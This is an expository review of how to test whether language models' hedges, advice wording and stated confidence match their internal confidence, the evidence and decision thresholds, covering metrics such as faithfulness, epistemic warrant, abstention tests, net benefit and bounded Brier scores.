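Counting words from a fixed list gives the same result whoever does it, but it ignores context. Hart, Allred and colleagues (2026), in *The Deontic Gap*, counted words such as "must", "should" and "have to" in human and AI writing, including answers by eleven models to requests for personal advice. The AI text contained fewer of them in every comparison. This doesn't show that AI advice is weaker, because a count would include "you must be exhausted", which is a guess, and miss "call an ambulance", which is an order. Hart and colleagues also warn that one form can have different functions, and they don't treat every "must" as an obligation.

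Cerda-Mardini and colleagues used ordered lists differently, to test how models choose words when the right order is known. Their July 2026 study covered nine models, from small open ones to GPT-5.4. They simulated 100 predictions by combining ten levels of likelihood, from 5% to 95%, with ten levels of certainty. For each prediction, a model saw 100 sampled probabilities (0.08, 0.06, 0.12 and so on) and a context such as floods, cancer or restaurant bookings. It then chose one of seven phrases for likelihood, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for uncertainty, from "completely uncertain" to "completely certain".

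To calculate the score, the researchers take every pair of predictions that received different phrases and find the share in which the stronger phrase went with the higher number. They then multiply this share by log(k)/log(7), where k is the number of phrases the model used, to penalise models that use only a few. A model that used three phrases in perfect order would score log(3)/log(7), or 0.56.

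For likelihood, GPT-5.4 scored 0.96, Qwen3-32B 0.78 and Qwen3-4B 0.70, and the other six models scored between 0.18 and 0.57. For uncertainty, scores ranged from 0.07 to 0.37, and GPT-5.4 scored highest. All the models kept to a few moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain".

The researchers suspected that the models had trouble summarising 100 raw numbers, so they repeated the test and gave the models the likelihood and certainty values directly. No model's score improved, and several small models did slightly worse, although the context now made less difference. The models therefore seem to have trouble choosing the phrase rather than doing the arithmetic.

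An ordering test can't detect a model that always chooses a phrase one step too strong. For likelihood, the researchers therefore also compared the models' choices with published probability ranges for each phrase. GPT-5.4 was off by 8 percentage points on average. Most of the others were off by 24 to 41 points and tended to overstate likelihood.

The low scores for uncertainty are less convincing. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues measured certainty by the hypothetical sample size behind each prediction, but the spread of the numbers shown to a model also depends on the likelihood. At the smallest sample size, 50, the standard deviation is about 3.5 percentage points when the likelihood is 5% and about 7 when it is 45%. A model that called the first prediction more certain would score lower, even though that description is sensible. When the researchers scored the phrases against the spread instead,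 GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.37 to 0.57.

The penalty for unused phrases also has a large effect on the score. A model that used two phrases in perfect order would score 0.36, while one that picked from all seven at random would score about 0.5. Because no simulated prediction had a standard deviation above about 7 points, a model could reasonably decide that none was "completely uncertain". The researchers acknowledge that the penalty may count against models that avoid extreme language for good reason.

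### Scoring "must" and "consider"

Certainty scores leave out much of the language that matters in medical text. *Almost Clinical* (2026) examined health records written by language models and found that requirements, such as "it is essential to", outnumbered expressions of probability or certainty in every type of document. To score these, a tester has to ask a different question. Instead of "How likely does this text make the claim sound?", the coder or judge should answer "How free does this text leave the reader to decline the action?" The two questions can have very different answers for the same sentence:

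| Wording | Stated certainty | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| "This could be a heart attack, so call an ambulance now." | Low | Strong, for calling |
| "It's definitely a cold, though you could ask a pharmacist." | High | Weak, for asking |
| "You should not stop these tablets suddenly." | None stated | Firm, against stopping |
| "The swelling should go down by Friday." | Fairly high | None |

The scale also needs to distinguish advice for an action from advice against it. *Resolving Conflicts in Clinical Guidelines using Argumentation* (2019) sets "must" at 1, "should" at 0.5, "may" at 0, "should not" at −0.5 and "must not" at −1, and separately records how strongly the guideline's writers believe that the action will work. The steps are equal only for convenience, so averaging the scores across an answer can mislead. An answer with one "must" and one "may" gets the same average as an answer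 with two "shoulds", although the two answers aren't equivalent.

Scoring each action separately, along with any condition attached to it, is safer than scoring the whole answer. "Call an ambulance if your face droops; otherwise, consider seeing your doctor" gives a strong direction for one situation and a weak one for the other. If the coder graded the whole answer by its strongest statement, a patient without a drooping face would appear to have received an order. The coder also has to identify the action. "It is essential to consider surgery" is a firm instruction to think about surgery, but it leaves open whether to have it.

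Coders should grade the wording without seeing the evidence. Guideline writers choose their verbs to fit the evidence. For example, *Evidence-based guidelines for physiotherapy management of patients with multiple myeloma* allows "must" only where the evidence supports a strong recommendation and ignoring the recommendation might cause harm. Such rules help writers decide how strong their advice ought to be, but a coder who applied them to a chatbot's answer might grade "should" as weaker because the trials were poor, which would hide the mismatch the test is meant to find.

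### Comparing words with internal confidence

With a score for decisiveness, a tester can check whether a model sounds as sure as it is. Yona and colleagues define the faithfulness of an answer as one minus the average gap between the decisiveness of each claim and the model's internal confidence in it:

faithfulness = 1 − (1/n) × Σ |decisiveness_i − confidence_i|

Here n is the number of claims in the answer. Confidence in each claim was estimated by asking the model the same question 20 more times and taking the share of those answers that did not contradict the claim.

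Suppose a model writes "This rash is probably eczema" and the judge scores its decisiveness at 0.7. If 12 of the 20 repeated answers also say eczema and the other eight name something else, the model's confidence is 0.6. The gap between the two is 0.1, so the faithfulness is 0.9. "This rash is eczema", with a decisiveness of 1, would have a faithfulness of 0.6. Neither faithfulness score would change if the rash were really ringworm. The formula also wouldn't score added advice such as "so you should use a steroid cream", although steroid cream can make ringworm worse.

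A model that is confident about most questions can get a high average score by never hedging. Yona and colleagues therefore sort the answers into ten bands by confidence and give each band equal weight, so that a model that never hedges scores 0.5, their baseline for wording unrelated to confidence. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) does the same and reports that current leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7.

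But wording that is unrelated to confidence can score more than 0.5. A model that attached a fifty-fifty hedge to every claim would be 0.25 away from its confidence on average, and would score 0.75. So a score of 0.7 doesn't prove that a model's hedges vary with its confidence. Gemini Ultra got the highest score in the 2024 tests, 0.70, when told to express its uncertainty, but Yona and colleagues found only a weak correlation between its decisiveness and its confidence. Testers should report that correlation as well as the faithfulness score.

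### Do models use hedges consistently on their own terms?

All these scores are based on the assumption that models should use "likely" as people do. In May 2026, Liu and Cohan dropped that assumption and tested whether 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, used their own hedges consistently on 11 datasets. A model that wrote "perhaps" whenever its confidence was 80% would be consistent, though it would mislead readers.

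The models were told to hedge precisely, with no more than one hedge in a sentence. The marker internal confidence of a hedge is the model's average internal confidence in the sentences that contain it. If a model wrote "probably" in three sentences and its confidence in them was 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the marker internal confidence of "probably" would be 0.8.

These values were fairly stable within one dataset. A value calculated on one set of questions differed from the model's confidence in new sentences from the same dataset by 0.08 to 0.16 on average, depending on the model. When Liu and Cohan applied the values to a different dataset, the average difference was 0.12 to 0.29, and for GPT-5 it rose from 0.11 to 0.26. Qwen3-32B's average confidence when it wrote "likely" was 0.57 on a set of hard factual questions and 0.96 on science exam questions. It was much more confident when it wrote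 "possibly" on the science questions (0.86) than when it wrote "likely" on the factual ones.

A model could still be useful if it always ranked its hedges in the same order. Liu and Cohan first counted the absence of a hedge as one of the markers, and when they removed unhedged sentences, the rankings became less consistent across datasets in 11 of 13 models. The average rank correlation between datasets fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, from 0.83 to 0.33 for GPT-5, and from 0.76 to 0.03 for Gemini 3 Flash. Most of the apparent consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging.

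There was still some order among the hedges. Of the six common hedges that Liu and Cohan list for Qwen3-32B, "might" and "possibly" had the two lowest values in 10 of the 11 datasets. "Probably" and "likely" were usually within 0.03 of each other, so small changes could swap their ranks. The software also made mistakes when extracting hedges. In GPT-5's sentence "Colder oceans are often more hostile to algae", it counted "often" as a hedge, though the word describes frequency. The models gave short answers to test questions, so the results may not apply to long answers that contain advice.

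### Human meaning or the model's own?

The argument for judging a model by its own usage is that consistent wording can be translated. If "possibly" always went with 80% confidence, software could replace it with "very likely" before anyone read it. A radiologist who used one tool for the same task every day might learn what its words mean without help. There is also no single human standard, because people interpret the same wording differently. In the survey that Liu and Cohan used, the middle half of people placed "improbable" between 5% and 22%, and the physicians and students surveyed by Griebenow and colleagues varied widely in how they would act on a weak recommendation.

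The ordinary meaning of words is still the better standard for advice to patients and clients. Someone who asks a chatbot about a lump sees one answer and can't work out from it how the model uses words differently from people. The poor transfer between datasets also weakens the case for translation, because a translation worked out on exam questions could be badly wrong for symptoms. The same standard suits directions, since readers of a model that consistently wrote "you must" for optional steps would still think they had no choice.

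Testers should use the range of human interpretations and not just the median. If the threshold for seeing a doctor is a 10% risk, a reader who takes "improbable" to mean 5% will stay at home and one who takes it to mean 22% will go. A phrase whose interpretations fall on both sides of the threshold is a poor choice even if the median is right.

Checking whether a model uses hedges consistently is most useful for finding the cause of a mismatch between its wording and its uncertainty. If the model uses each hedge in a consistent but unusual sense, it may be enough to convert the hedges into the probabilities they stand for. No single conversion will work if the hedges change meaning between tasks.

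## What should the wording be compared with?

After scoring how firmly a piece of advice is worded, a tester needs a reference standard to judge how firm it should be. Researchers use four: what happened later, the model's internal confidence, the certainty of the evidence, and test cases built so that the right amount of doubt is known in advance.

| Standard | What it can show | What it can't show |
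|---|---|---|
| Later outcomes | Whether events given a 90% probability happen nine times in ten | Whether one piece of advice was reasonable at the time |
| Internal confidence | Whether the wording fits how consistently the model gives the answer | Whether the answer is right |
| Certainty of evidence | Whether research supports a claim as well as the wording implies | Whether the claim applies to this person or will survive new trials |
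| Constructed cases | Whether the model notices a gap that the tester put there | How the model handles ordinary doubt, when nobody knows the right amount |

### One piece of advice, four verdicts

Suppose a man with a painful shoulder asks a chatbot whether to have a steroid injection, and it replies, "You should have the injection." He has it, and a month later the pain has gone. A tester puts the same question to the model 20 more times and gets the same recommendation 19 times. But the evidence for the injection is of low certainty, and nothing else about the choice justifies a strong recommendation. The tester also deliberately left out whether the man has diabetes, which matters because steroid injections can raise blood sugar.

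The advice passes when its wording is compared with the outcome or with the model's internal confidence. It fails when compared with the certainty of the evidence, because "should" is too strong. It also fails as a constructed case, because a good answer would have asked about diabetes or made the advice conditional on it.

The good outcome is the weakest of these four pieces of evidence. Shoulder pain often goes away without treatment, and nobody can observe what would have happened to the same man without the injection. Good advice can also look wrong by chance. If 20 people each have a 5% chance of a heart attack and rightly go to hospital, about 19 will turn out not to have had one. Outcomes are more informative over many similar cases, but collecting them can take years. Researchers often use exam questions instead, because the answer key is available immediately.

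Outcomes and evidence can also conflict. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* includes 395 medical practices that were standard until a randomised trial contradicted them. The study gives nearly all of them a high evidence grade for the period before the trial, although it assigned the grades automatically. Firm advice to follow one of these highly graded practices would have matched the evidence before the trial but failed when judged by the trial's outcomes. A tester should use the earlier evidence to judge whether an adviser used the available information well, but a patient deciding what to do today needs the later trial.

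### Estimating a model's internal confidence

The easiest way to estimate a model's confidence is to ask for a rating, such as a number from 0 to 100, along with the answer. This works with any chatbot. But the model generates the number the same way as the rest of its text, so the number is another form of stated certainty and may have little to do with how the model arrived at its answer.

Word probabilities are a more direct measure. Before a language model writes each token (a word or part of a word), it computes a score for every token it could write next and converts the scores into probabilities. In a multiple-choice question, the tester can read the scores for the letters A to D and calculate the probability of A:

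p_A = exp(s_A) / Σ exp(s_k)

Here s_A is the score for A, and the sum covers all four letters. If the scores are 3, 1, 0 and 0, the probability of A is 81%.

Next-word probabilities are harder to interpret in ordinary prose. A model that is sure of a diagnosis may divide its probability between "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction", which mean the same thing. These probabilities also describe text rather than patients. Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, warn against treating them as pre-test probabilities. A pre-test probability is the chance, before any test, that a patient has a disease. Some companies also don't give outsiders access to next-word probabilities.

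The third method is to ask the same question repeatedly and take the share of answers that agree, as Yona and colleagues did. A related measure, semantic entropy, groups answers that mean the same thing and calculates how widely they are spread:

entropy = −Σ p_c × ln(p_c)

Here p_c is the share of answers in group c. For ten answers, the entropy is 0 if they all agree, 0.61 if seven give one diagnosis and three give another, and 0.69 if two diagnoses get five each. This method works on free text, but it takes many runs, and someone has to decide whether "see a doctor soon" means the same as "see a doctor this week".

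A model can also give the same wrong answer every time. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* measured confidence by how often a model's repeated answers agreed. It found that even the best models tested, including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, were overconfident despite low accuracy.

In early medical tests, word probabilities were better than stated confidence at telling right answers from wrong ones. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam, mostly in mid-2024. Every model's typical stated confidence was between 90 and 100, whether its answers were right or wrong. Stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.5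 (chance) for the weakest model and about 0.7 for GPT-4o, the best. GPT-4o's word probabilities had an AUROC of 0.87. Its answers were right 98% of the time when their word probability was above the best cut-off, which was close to 100%, and 66% of the time when it was below.

*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) compared the two measures across a wider range of tasks. The study tested 30 open models on eight tasks with fixed answers, such as judging grammar or answering general knowledge questions. Each model stated its confidence from 0 to 10, and the researchers compared this with the probability the model assigned to its chosen answer. Across individual answers, the average correlation was only 0.135.

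Averaging the scores for each combination of model, task and prompt before comparing them gave a much stronger correlation, 0.48. Much of that correlation arose because models trained to follow instructions, as chatbots are, tended to score higher on both measures than models without that training. Among the instruction-trained models alone, the correlation between the averages was almost exactly zero. A tester who compared only averages could therefore wrongly conclude that a model's stated confidence follows its internal confidence from one answer to the next.

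Criticism, approval and even irrelevant text at the start of a prompt raised stated confidence and weakened its relationship with word probabilities. Telling the models to base their stated confidence on their internal probabilities made no significant difference.

Word probabilities are often miscalibrated too, so Zhang and colleagues didn't treat them as the truth, and a low correlation doesn't show which measure is at fault. Their tasks weren't medical, and they studied numbers rather than hedges. Newer models may also do better. The conference abstract *Confidence Calibration of Large Language Models under Medical Predictions* (Gu, Wyss and colleagues, November 2026) reports that internal and stated confidence have both become better calibrated as models have improved, and that internal measures are at least as good as stated ones, but it doesn't include figures. A tester should check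 any of these estimates against known answers to similar questions before using it as a standard.

### Can a model's activations reveal the strength of the evidence?

A model's internal confidence usually concerns whether its answer is right. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* examined whether models also contain information about how well research supports a claim. The June 2026 study collected 45,134 clinical claims from six public sources and graded the certainty of 20,611 of them as high, moderate, low or very low. It tested 22 open-weight models, whose internal computations anyone can inspect, with 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters.

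The study recorded each model's activations at the last token for each claim and trained a simple classifier to predict the claim's grade from them. On claims it hadn't seen, the classifier's median AUROC across the 22 models was 71.8, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The study then asked the models to choose one of the four grades. They chose correctly about 22% of the time, with or without worked examples, compared with 25% for random guessing. The result without examples covers only 16 models, because the other six gave no usable grades.

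The accuracy figures can mislead because nearly half of the test claims (1,501 of 3,093) had low-certainty evidence. Answering "low" every time would have scored 49%, slightly better than the classifier's 47%. It is fairer to compare how well each method ranked the claims. The classifier's ranking had a median correlation of 0.34 with the true grades, while the models' stated grades had a correlation of about zero.

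Several controls tested what the classifier was detecting. One was a second classifier that used only the words and letter sequences in each claim, without a language model. It did better than the first, with an AUROC of 78.9. Combining the two gave a worse result than the text-only classifier alone, and activations from none of the 22 models improved on it. The study also compared how often each method correctly ranked pairs of claims with different grades. The text-only classifier was better by 8 to 9 percentage points, even for pairs with relatively similar wording.

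The activations gave much better results than a classifier based on hedges, claim length and word frequency, so the signal wasn't simply a count of hedges. But it depended heavily on where a claim came from. Each source had its own writing style and its own mix of grades, so a claim's style was a clue to its grade. When the classifier was trained on two grading systems and tested on a third, the AUROC fell to 52.0, about chance. A general representation of evidence strength should have carried over to the third system at least partly.

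Given these controls, the result can't show that models internally assess the evidence, though they might do so in a form that a simple classifier can't detect. The classifier also can't replace a guideline's own grades, because it could fail on any new topic or grading system.

The stated grades may also have been poor because the models had too little information. About 96% of the graded claims were findings from single trials, and their grades came from an automatic score for each trial's risk of bias. A model saw only a short claim, which might not mention how the trial was run. A specialist given only the claim might have done no better. A fairer test would give the model the details of the trials, or name a published recommendation and ask how the panel graded its evidence.

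### Removing the right answer

In a constructed case, the tester creates the doubt. For *When Confidence Fails* (August 2026), Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues replaced the correct option in each of 500 four-option questions from Indian medical entrance exams with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". A model that chose this option got credit for abstention (declining to answer), and any other choice was wrong.

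Each model also stated its confidence, which allowed the researchers to calculate an Unsafe Confident Error Rate:

Unsafe Confident Error Rate = wrong answers with stated confidence of at least 80% / all answers

If a model answers 100 questions, gets 60 wrong and states at least 80% confidence in 45 of those 60, its rate is 45%.

| Model | Abstained | Chose a wrong option | Unsafe Confident Error Rate | Average stated confidence |
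|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 61.8% | 42.8% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 36.8% | 63.2% | 42.4% | 87.1% |
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 80.8% | 18.6% | 69.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 23.8% | 76.2% | 76.0% | 99.8% |

The fifth model, Llama 3 8B, abstained in 15.6% of cases, but its other results are inconsistent because its rate of confident errors (82.8%) is higher than its overall error rate (79.8%).

GPT-4o's results show a gap between two of the standards, internal confidence and accuracy. Its stated confidence averaged 86.3%, close to the 88.3% average probability of its chosen letters. On average, then, its stated confidence matched its internal confidence fairly well, but only 38.2% of its answers were right.

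GPT-5 chose wrong options more often than GPT-4o, but it made confident errors less than half as often because it usually stated lower confidence when it was wrong. Which model is safer depends on whether the user sees the stated confidence. A doctor who sees it might catch many of GPT-5's errors, but a patient who sees only the chosen answer would be better off with the model that abstains more.

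One weakness of this design is that removing the correct option doesn't remove any information about the patient. If a model knows the right diagnosis and sees that it isn't listed, "insufficient information" is not literally true. The low abstention rates in the August study may therefore partly reflect a badly worded option. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) avoids this problem by testing two situations separately. When the researchers remove the correct answer, the right choice is "None of the other answers is correct." When they remove the case details, it is "There is not enough information to answer this question."

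Tahermazandarani and colleagues also tried adding warnings to the original questions, with the correct option still present. The warnings ranged from a mild note that some clinical details might be incomplete to an instruction to answer cautiously if uncertain. They hardly changed the models' confidence. Under the strongest warning, GPT-4o's average fell from 90.9% to 89.5% and GPT-5's from 80.9% to 79.8%. The researchers regard this as a failure to recognise uncertainty, but the questions were as answerable as before, and accuracy barely changed either. GPT-4o got 78.4% right without a warning and 80.4% with the strongest one. There was little reason for a well-calibrated model's confidence to fall, although GPT-4o's was too high to begin with. This kind of test needs to remove something that the answer depends on.

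### Extra options and missing answers

In *CLEAR* (May 2026), Guo, Yan and colleagues varied the number of wrong options and the wording of the option to abstain. They tested 17 models on questions from Indian entrance exams, the US licensing exam and the *JAMA* Clinical Challenges, a series of difficult real cases that ask "What would you do next?" They used 1,200 questions from each source, or 400 for the two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2.

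Each question began with the correct answer and one wrong option. The researchers then added more wrong options one at a time. Accuracy fell with each addition, though generally by less in larger models. Next, they replaced the correct answer with "None of the above". On the *JAMA* cases with three wrong options, GPT-4o chose "None of the above" about 30% of the time and GPT-5.2 about 50%. Random choice would give 25%, and several smaller models scored below that.

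When only the wording of the abstention option changed, GPT-5.2's abstention rate on the same cases fell from just over 50% for "None of the above" to 25% for "I don't know" and 20% for "I need assistance". A single abstention rate therefore doesn't measure a fixed tendency towards caution. The three phrases also differ slightly in meaning, because a model can choose "None of the above" when it knows enough to rule out every other option.

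When the researchers offered "None of the above" and "I don't know" together, the models chose "I don't know" in only 5% to 9% of cases on average, depending on the source of the questions, and chose wrong options in 52% to 71%. GPT-5.2 chose "I don't know" less than 1% of the time. Adding the option increased wrong choices in some models, but the evidence for GPT-5.2 is mixed. When it answered directly, its wrong choices rose by 3 percentage points on the *JAMA* cases and fell by 2 on the US exam questions, differences small enough to be chance in a sample of 400. When it reasoned step by step, its wrong choices fell by 6 points on the *JAMA* cases and rose by 7 on the exam questions.

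Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Knowing When to Abstain*. Giving medical models an explicit option to abstain made them consistently abstain more safely, and it helped far more than altering the questions did. The two findings may be compatible, because the models in *CLEAR* already had one way to abstain before the researchers added "I don't know".

Guo and colleagues define the "humility deficit" as a model's accuracy when the right answer is present minus its abstention rate when it is missing. They report that the deficit generally grows with model size, but this doesn't show that larger models are less cautious. A tiny model that guesses at random among four options would score 25% on both measures, so its deficit would be zero. A model with 80% accuracy and 50% abstention would have a deficit of 30 points, although it abstains twice as often.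 Testers should report the two rates separately.

If the best next step is missing from the options in a *JAMA* case, the second-best may still be reasonable, and a doctor might choose it over "None of the above". The researchers acknowledge that they didn't examine how close the wrong options were to the right one. These tests also require the model to pick from a list, so they can show whether it detects a missing answer, but not whether it would write "you must" or "you could consider" to a patient.

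### Advice that has no checkable answer

Advice often can't be checked against a known correct answer. Whether someone should change career or keep more of their savings in cash depends partly on their circumstances and values, and even the outcome may not show whether the choice was right. In *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, Vardi and Sedoc (2026) propose judging such advice by how far the situation can change before the recommendation changes. They call this the recommendation's epistemic warrant.

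Their test applies to choices between two options. Suppose someone asks whether to use $1,000 to repay a credit card or keep it in a savings account, and the model recommends repaying the card. The tester then varies the question in four stages:

1. Ask the identical question ten more times.
2. Reword it without changing the decision, for example by swapping the order of the options or asking which is worse instead of which is better.
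3. Make the situation more specific, for example by adding that the person has no other money for next month's rent.
4. Make the situation broader or move to a related one, for example by replacing the credit card with an interest-free loan.

A recommendation has "No Warrant" if it changes in either of the first two stages, "Conditional Warrant" if it first changes in the third, "Basic Warrant" if it changes only in the fourth, and "Strong Warrant" if it never changes. In this example, a sensible model would change its advice for the person who needs the money for rent, so the recommendation to repay would have Conditional Warrant.

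In September 2026, Vardi and Sedoc published results for seven models on 100 everyday questions, such as whether a motorcycle or a train is safer. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the OpenAI models tested, gave 25 recommendations with No Warrant and 36 with Strong Warrant. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, gave 81 with No Warrant and 15 with Strong Warrant.

The confidence a model stated often differed from the confidence that was warranted. One question was whether a musician would do better to sell 100 tickets for a 100-seat venue or 750 for a 1,000-seat one. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5.4 mini both stated 100% confidence, but their answers changed when the researchers repeated or reworded the question. When choosing whether Spanish or Russian was more useful to learn, Claude Haiku 4.5 stated only 45% confidence, but its choice never changed.

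The researchers had no right answers to check against, so they compared warrant with how far people agreed. About 21 people answered each question, and the agreement score was the difference between the two sides divided by the total, so a split of 16 to 4 would score 0.6. Warrant tended to be stronger on questions where people agreed more, with correlations between 0.37 and 0.59 in six of the seven models. But agreement doesn't measure whether an answer is right. People split almost evenly on whether an electric car or a train uses less energy per person, a factual question that many may not have known the answer to.

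In a second check, experts wrote or reviewed 40 questions designed to fit the four categories. GPT-5.6 Sol's results matched the intended category for 60% of the questions, and GPT-4.1 nano's did for 30%. Random assignment would match 25%.

The scoring is strict, because a single changed answer fails a stage. A model that gives the same answer 95% of the time has only a 60% chance of giving it ten times in a row (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60), so it would often get No Warrant despite clearly favoring one answer. The method can also rate answers too highly. The variations tested may not include one that would change the answer, and, as Vardi and Sedoc point out, a "stubborn" model that never changed its answer would get Strong Warrant for everything, including its mistakes.

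Even Strong Warrant doesn't justify "you must" by itself, because it doesn't account for what the reader would lose by choosing wrongly. The third stage is the most useful for wording, because it identifies the facts that would reverse the advice. In the savings example, the model could ask whether the person has other money for rent or write "You should repay the card, unless you need this money for rent."

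## Which scores reveal the errors that change decisions?

An error in a risk estimate changes the advice only if it puts a case on the wrong side of the decision threshold, but expected calibration error measures only the size of the gap between estimated and true risk. Suppose patients should go to hospital if their risk of a serious illness is above 10%. One model estimates 30% for a group whose true risk is 20%, and correctly advises everyone to go to hospital. Another estimates 8% for a group whose true risk is 12%, and wrongly advises everyone to stay at home. The second model would have a better expected calibration error, because its gap is 4 percentage points and the first model's is 10.

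The harm an error does also depends on who is making the decision. In an example from Hu and Wu's *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024), a forecaster predicts a 40% chance of rain on days when the true chance is 20%, and 60% on days when it is 80%. Someone who carries an umbrella when the chance is above 50% loses nothing by trusting these forecasts. Someone with a threshold of 30% would be worse off, because they would carry an umbrella on all the days with a 20% chance of rain.

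### Net benefit

If the tester knows the threshold, net benefit measures the quality of the decisions directly:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

Here n is the number of people, TP (true positives) is the number who needed the action and were advised to take it, FP (false positives) is the number who were advised to take it but didn't need it, and t is the decision threshold. At a threshold of 10%, t/(1 − t) is 1/9, so the harm of one needless hospital visit is counted as a ninth of the benefit of one necessary visit.

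In a group of 1,000 patients with a true risk of 12%, 120 are ill and 880 are not. Sending them all to hospital has a net benefit of 120 − 880/9, or about 22 net true positives, while sending nobody has a net benefit of zero. The model that estimates 8% sends nobody, so it loses about 22 net true positives per 1,000 patients. This is as bad as missing 22 ill people it could have found without any needless visits. The model that estimates 30% for patients with a true risk of 20% has a net benefit of 200 − 800/9, or about 111 per 1,000. An exact estimate of 20% would give the same result, so this model's error doesn't reduce the net benefit.

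Testers usually compare a model with two policies, advising everyone to act and advising nobody to act. Hoessly (2026), in *Why Decision Curves Go Above or Below Treat-All and Treat-None*, shows that each comparison depends on one proportion. A model is better than advising nobody if, among the people it advises to act, the proportion who need to is above the threshold. It is better than advising everyone if, among the people it doesn't advise to act, the proportion who need to is below the threshold. The model that estimates 8% fails the second comparison, because 12% of the people it advises to stay at home are ill.

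Hoessly also splits net benefit into two terms:

net benefit = s/(1 − t) × [(average estimate − t) + (actual rate − average estimate)]

Here s is the proportion of people the model advises to act, and both averages cover only those people. The first term, enrichment, is the net benefit the model would have if its estimates were right. The second, the calibration term, is the real net benefit minus that figure. For the model that estimates 30%, enrichment is (0.30 − 0.10)/0.9, or 0.222, and the calibration term is (0.20 − 0.30)/0.9, or −0.111. A hospital that trusted the estimates would expect twice the benefit it actually gets.

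But the calibration term doesn't measure the harm done by miscalibration. It is negative for the model that estimates 30%, although that model's error changes no decisions. For the model that estimates 8%, both terms are zero because the model sends nobody to hospital, even though miscalibration is its only fault.

*Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (Millard, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025) describes a better method for this purpose. For each threshold, the method finds the highest net benefit that any cut-off on the model's estimates could give, then subtracts the model's actual net benefit. The model that estimates 30% has a gap of zero, and the model that estimates 8% has a gap of 22 per 1,000. A large gap means that recalibration could help. If the gap is small but the net benefit is poor, the model needs better information about the patients. The gap will look too large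 in a small test, because the best cut-off in hindsight partly reflects chance.

Net benefit also depends on how common the problem is, and test sets often contain a far higher share of serious cases than real life does. Suppose half of the 100 patients in a test are having a heart attack, and a chatbot sends 45 of those 50 to hospital, along with 20 of the other 50. At a 10% threshold its net benefit is 0.45 − 0.20/9, or about 0.43 per person, which looks excellent. Now suppose that only 2% of the people who ask about chest pain are having a heart attack, and the chatbot still sends 90% of them and 40% of everyone else to hospital. Out of 1,000 people, it would send 18 of the 20 having heart attacks and 392 of the other 980. Its net benefit would be 0.018 − 0.392/9, or about −0.026 per person, so ignoring it would be better. Flores and colleagues make such adjustments in their paper on clinical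 priorities, and recommend calculating scores over a range of plausible rates because the rate among future patients is often uncertain.

An average over everyone can also hide harm to particular groups. In an example of Hoessly's, the treatment threshold is 50% and a model estimates the risk of each of 100 patients at either 80% or 20%. Both estimates are right on average, so the model is perfectly calibrated for the population as a whole, and using it is better than treating everyone or treating no one. But the true risk is only 40% for the men with an estimate of 80%, and it is 60% for the women with an estimate of 20%. Using the model is therefore worse for men than treating none of them, and worse for women than treating all of them.

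### When the threshold is uncertain

Testers often don't know the exact threshold. For example, recommended thresholds for taking tamoxifen to prevent breast cancer range from a risk of 1.66% to 3%. One solution is to average the results over many thresholds, as the Brier score already does.

At a threshold t, let the loss be:

loss(t) = 2 × [t × FP/n + (1 − t) × FN/n]

Here FN (false negatives) is the number of people who needed to act but weren't advised to. The Brier score averages this loss over all thresholds from 0 to 1. Suppose a model estimates a 70% risk for someone who turns out to be ill. It gives the wrong advice only at thresholds above 70%, and adding up the losses at those thresholds gives 0.09, which matches the usual formula, (1 − 0.7)².

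Every proper scoring rule is a weighted sum of losses at different thresholds, and the rules differ only in their weights. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. Log loss weights each threshold t by 1/(t(1 − t)), so a threshold of 1% counts about 25 times as much as one of 50%. Log loss is therefore more sensitive than the Brier score to errors about rare but catastrophic events.

Critics of the Brier score have objected that it includes thresholds that no doctor would use. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, respond by averaging only over a plausible range, from a to b. Their bounded Brier score needs two ordinary Brier calculations:

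average loss = [average of (y − p′)² − average of (y − y′)²] / (b − a)

Here y is 1 if the person needed to act and 0 if not. p′ is the model's estimate, moved to the nearest end of the range if it lies outside the range, and y′ is the outcome moved in the same way. If the range is 5% to 15%, an estimate of 22% becomes 15%, because all estimates above 15% lead to the same decisions within the range.

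The choice of range can change which model looks better. Suppose two models assess the same patients, whose true risk is 12%. One model estimates 8% and the other 22%. In the table, "extra" means compared with an exact estimate of 12%.

| Score | Estimate of 8% | Estimate of 22% |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 4 points | 10 points |
| Extra Brier score | 0.0016 | 0.0100 |
| Extra average loss, thresholds from 5% to 20% | 0.011 | 0.043 |
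| Extra average loss, thresholds from 5% to 15% | 0.016 | 0.009 |
| Net true positives lost per 1,000 people, threshold of 10% | 22 | 0 |

The estimate of 8% leads to wrong decisions at thresholds between 8% and 12%, and the estimate of 22% does so at thresholds between 12% and 22%. Raising the top of the threshold range from 15% to 20% adds many more errors for the model that estimates 22%. Testers should choose the range before they see the results and explain why anyone would use a threshold at either end.

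Flores and Schiff's team tested the bounded score on four models of breast cancer risk, one of which they had modified to focus on decisions at a 2% threshold. The modified model had the worst ordinary Brier score, 0.0415 against 0.0263 for each of the others. Between thresholds of 1.66% and 3%, however, its bounded score was the best, 0.000545 against 0.000662. A doctor who used the ordinary score to choose a model for decisions about tamoxifen would have picked the wrong one. The modified model's advantage is modest, and none of the models was good at separating women who would develop cancer from those who wouldn't, with AUROCs between 0.57 and 0.61.

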